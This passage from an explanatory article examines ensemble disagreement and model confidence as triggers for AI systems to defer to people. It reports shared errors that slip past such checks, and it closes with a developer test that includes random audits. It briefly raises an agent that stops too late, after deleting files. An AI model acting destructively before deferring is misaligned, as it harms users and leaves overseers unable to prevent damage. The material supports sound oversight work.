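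When the researchers replaced the passages in the conversation task, the share of questions the system answered fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. This shows that LoRA members can respond to a shift in their inputs. On multiple-choice questions, however, 2–11% of the answers that passed the test were wrong, depending on the model and task. Manchingal and colleagues note that errors from the shared pretrained model can remain even when all members agree. Their main comparisons leave out the entropy of a single fine-tuned member. The nearest substitute, which samples weights around one member, detected wrong answers about as well as pooled entropy did.

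Agreement also does not show that a request is safe. Gemma's members agreed on a response to 97% of harmful requests and 38% of ordinary ones. They agreed on the harmful requests because safety training had taught them all to refuse. If training had taught them all to comply, a disagreement rule would not have flagged these requests.

### Tests with agents and larger models

Few tests at large scale use disagreement between separately trained members as a trigger. Hamidieh and colleagues included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a test on factual questions, but both models are now old. There seems to be no published test in which an agent built on a current frontier model asks for help when members of a fine-tune or pretrain ensemble disagree.

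Studies of agents and reasoning more often vary something other than the weights. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* runs each of four models repeatedly on 200 tasks. *DiscoUQ* (2026) gives five agents different roles, such as devil's advocate, and uses the share that vote for the winning answer as its baseline measure of confidence. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares different reasoning paths within one model. Across its five models and three benchmarks, answers with low agreement were wrong 40% to 70% of the time, while unanimous answers were generally wrong less than 15% of the time. Agreement within one model therefore helps predict errors, and an ensemble has to predict them better to justify the extra compute. But one model's reasoning paths all come from the same weights, so a gap in the model's knowledge can affect all of them.

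A system can also ask for help based on one model's stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to consult an all-knowing model whenever their confidence fell below a set threshold. Instructions that worked for GPT-4o failed for Gemma 3, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Rewording the instructions fixed this. A confidence threshold that works for one model can therefore fail for another, just as a fixed disagreement threshold can fail when the network's size changes.

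Agents also have to ask for help in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, suggests measuring whether an agent stops at the first step where the reason to stop is visible. The threshold tests above don't measure this timing, so a rule that flags the right tasks would score well on them even if it flagged each one too late to prevent harm, such as after the agent had deleted files.

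### A check before relying on the rule

A developer can test for shared errors before letting disagreement decide when a system acts. The test needs inputs with a distribution shift like the one expected in use, and people or records that can supply the right answers. It has four steps:

1. Fix the number of requests, and count the errors caught by random requests, one model's uncertainty, pooled entropy and disagreement.
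2. Count the errors on which the members barely disagree. No practical threshold on disagreement will catch these.
3. Add a member from a separate pretraining run, fine-tuned on the same task and about as accurate as the others. Count how many of the hidden errors now cause disagreement, and how many right decisions do too.
4. Repeat the third step with another member fine-tuned from the original checkpoint. The difference shows what the separate pretraining run added.

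In the earlier example, suppose the members agreed on 860 of the 1,000 decisions, including the 60 shared errors. The new member disagrees on 24 of those errors and on 80 of the 800 right decisions, so the system can now flag up to 64 errors instead of 40. About 23% of the 104 newly flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 7% of the 860 on which the original members agreed, so the new requests are worth making if people have time for them. The system still doesn't flag the other 36 errors. Some may persist however many pretraining runs the members come from, as the preference for lists did in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

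A developer who can't afford a second large pretraining run could use another developer's model, or a small one, as Zhou and colleagues did. But if the new member is much less accurate, many of its disagreements with the other members will be its own mistakes.

The check has to continue after the system is in use. People see only the decisions that the system refers to them, so they learn nothing about errors on which the members agree. To find those errors, they need to review a random sample of the decisions the system made without asking for help. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions without an error.
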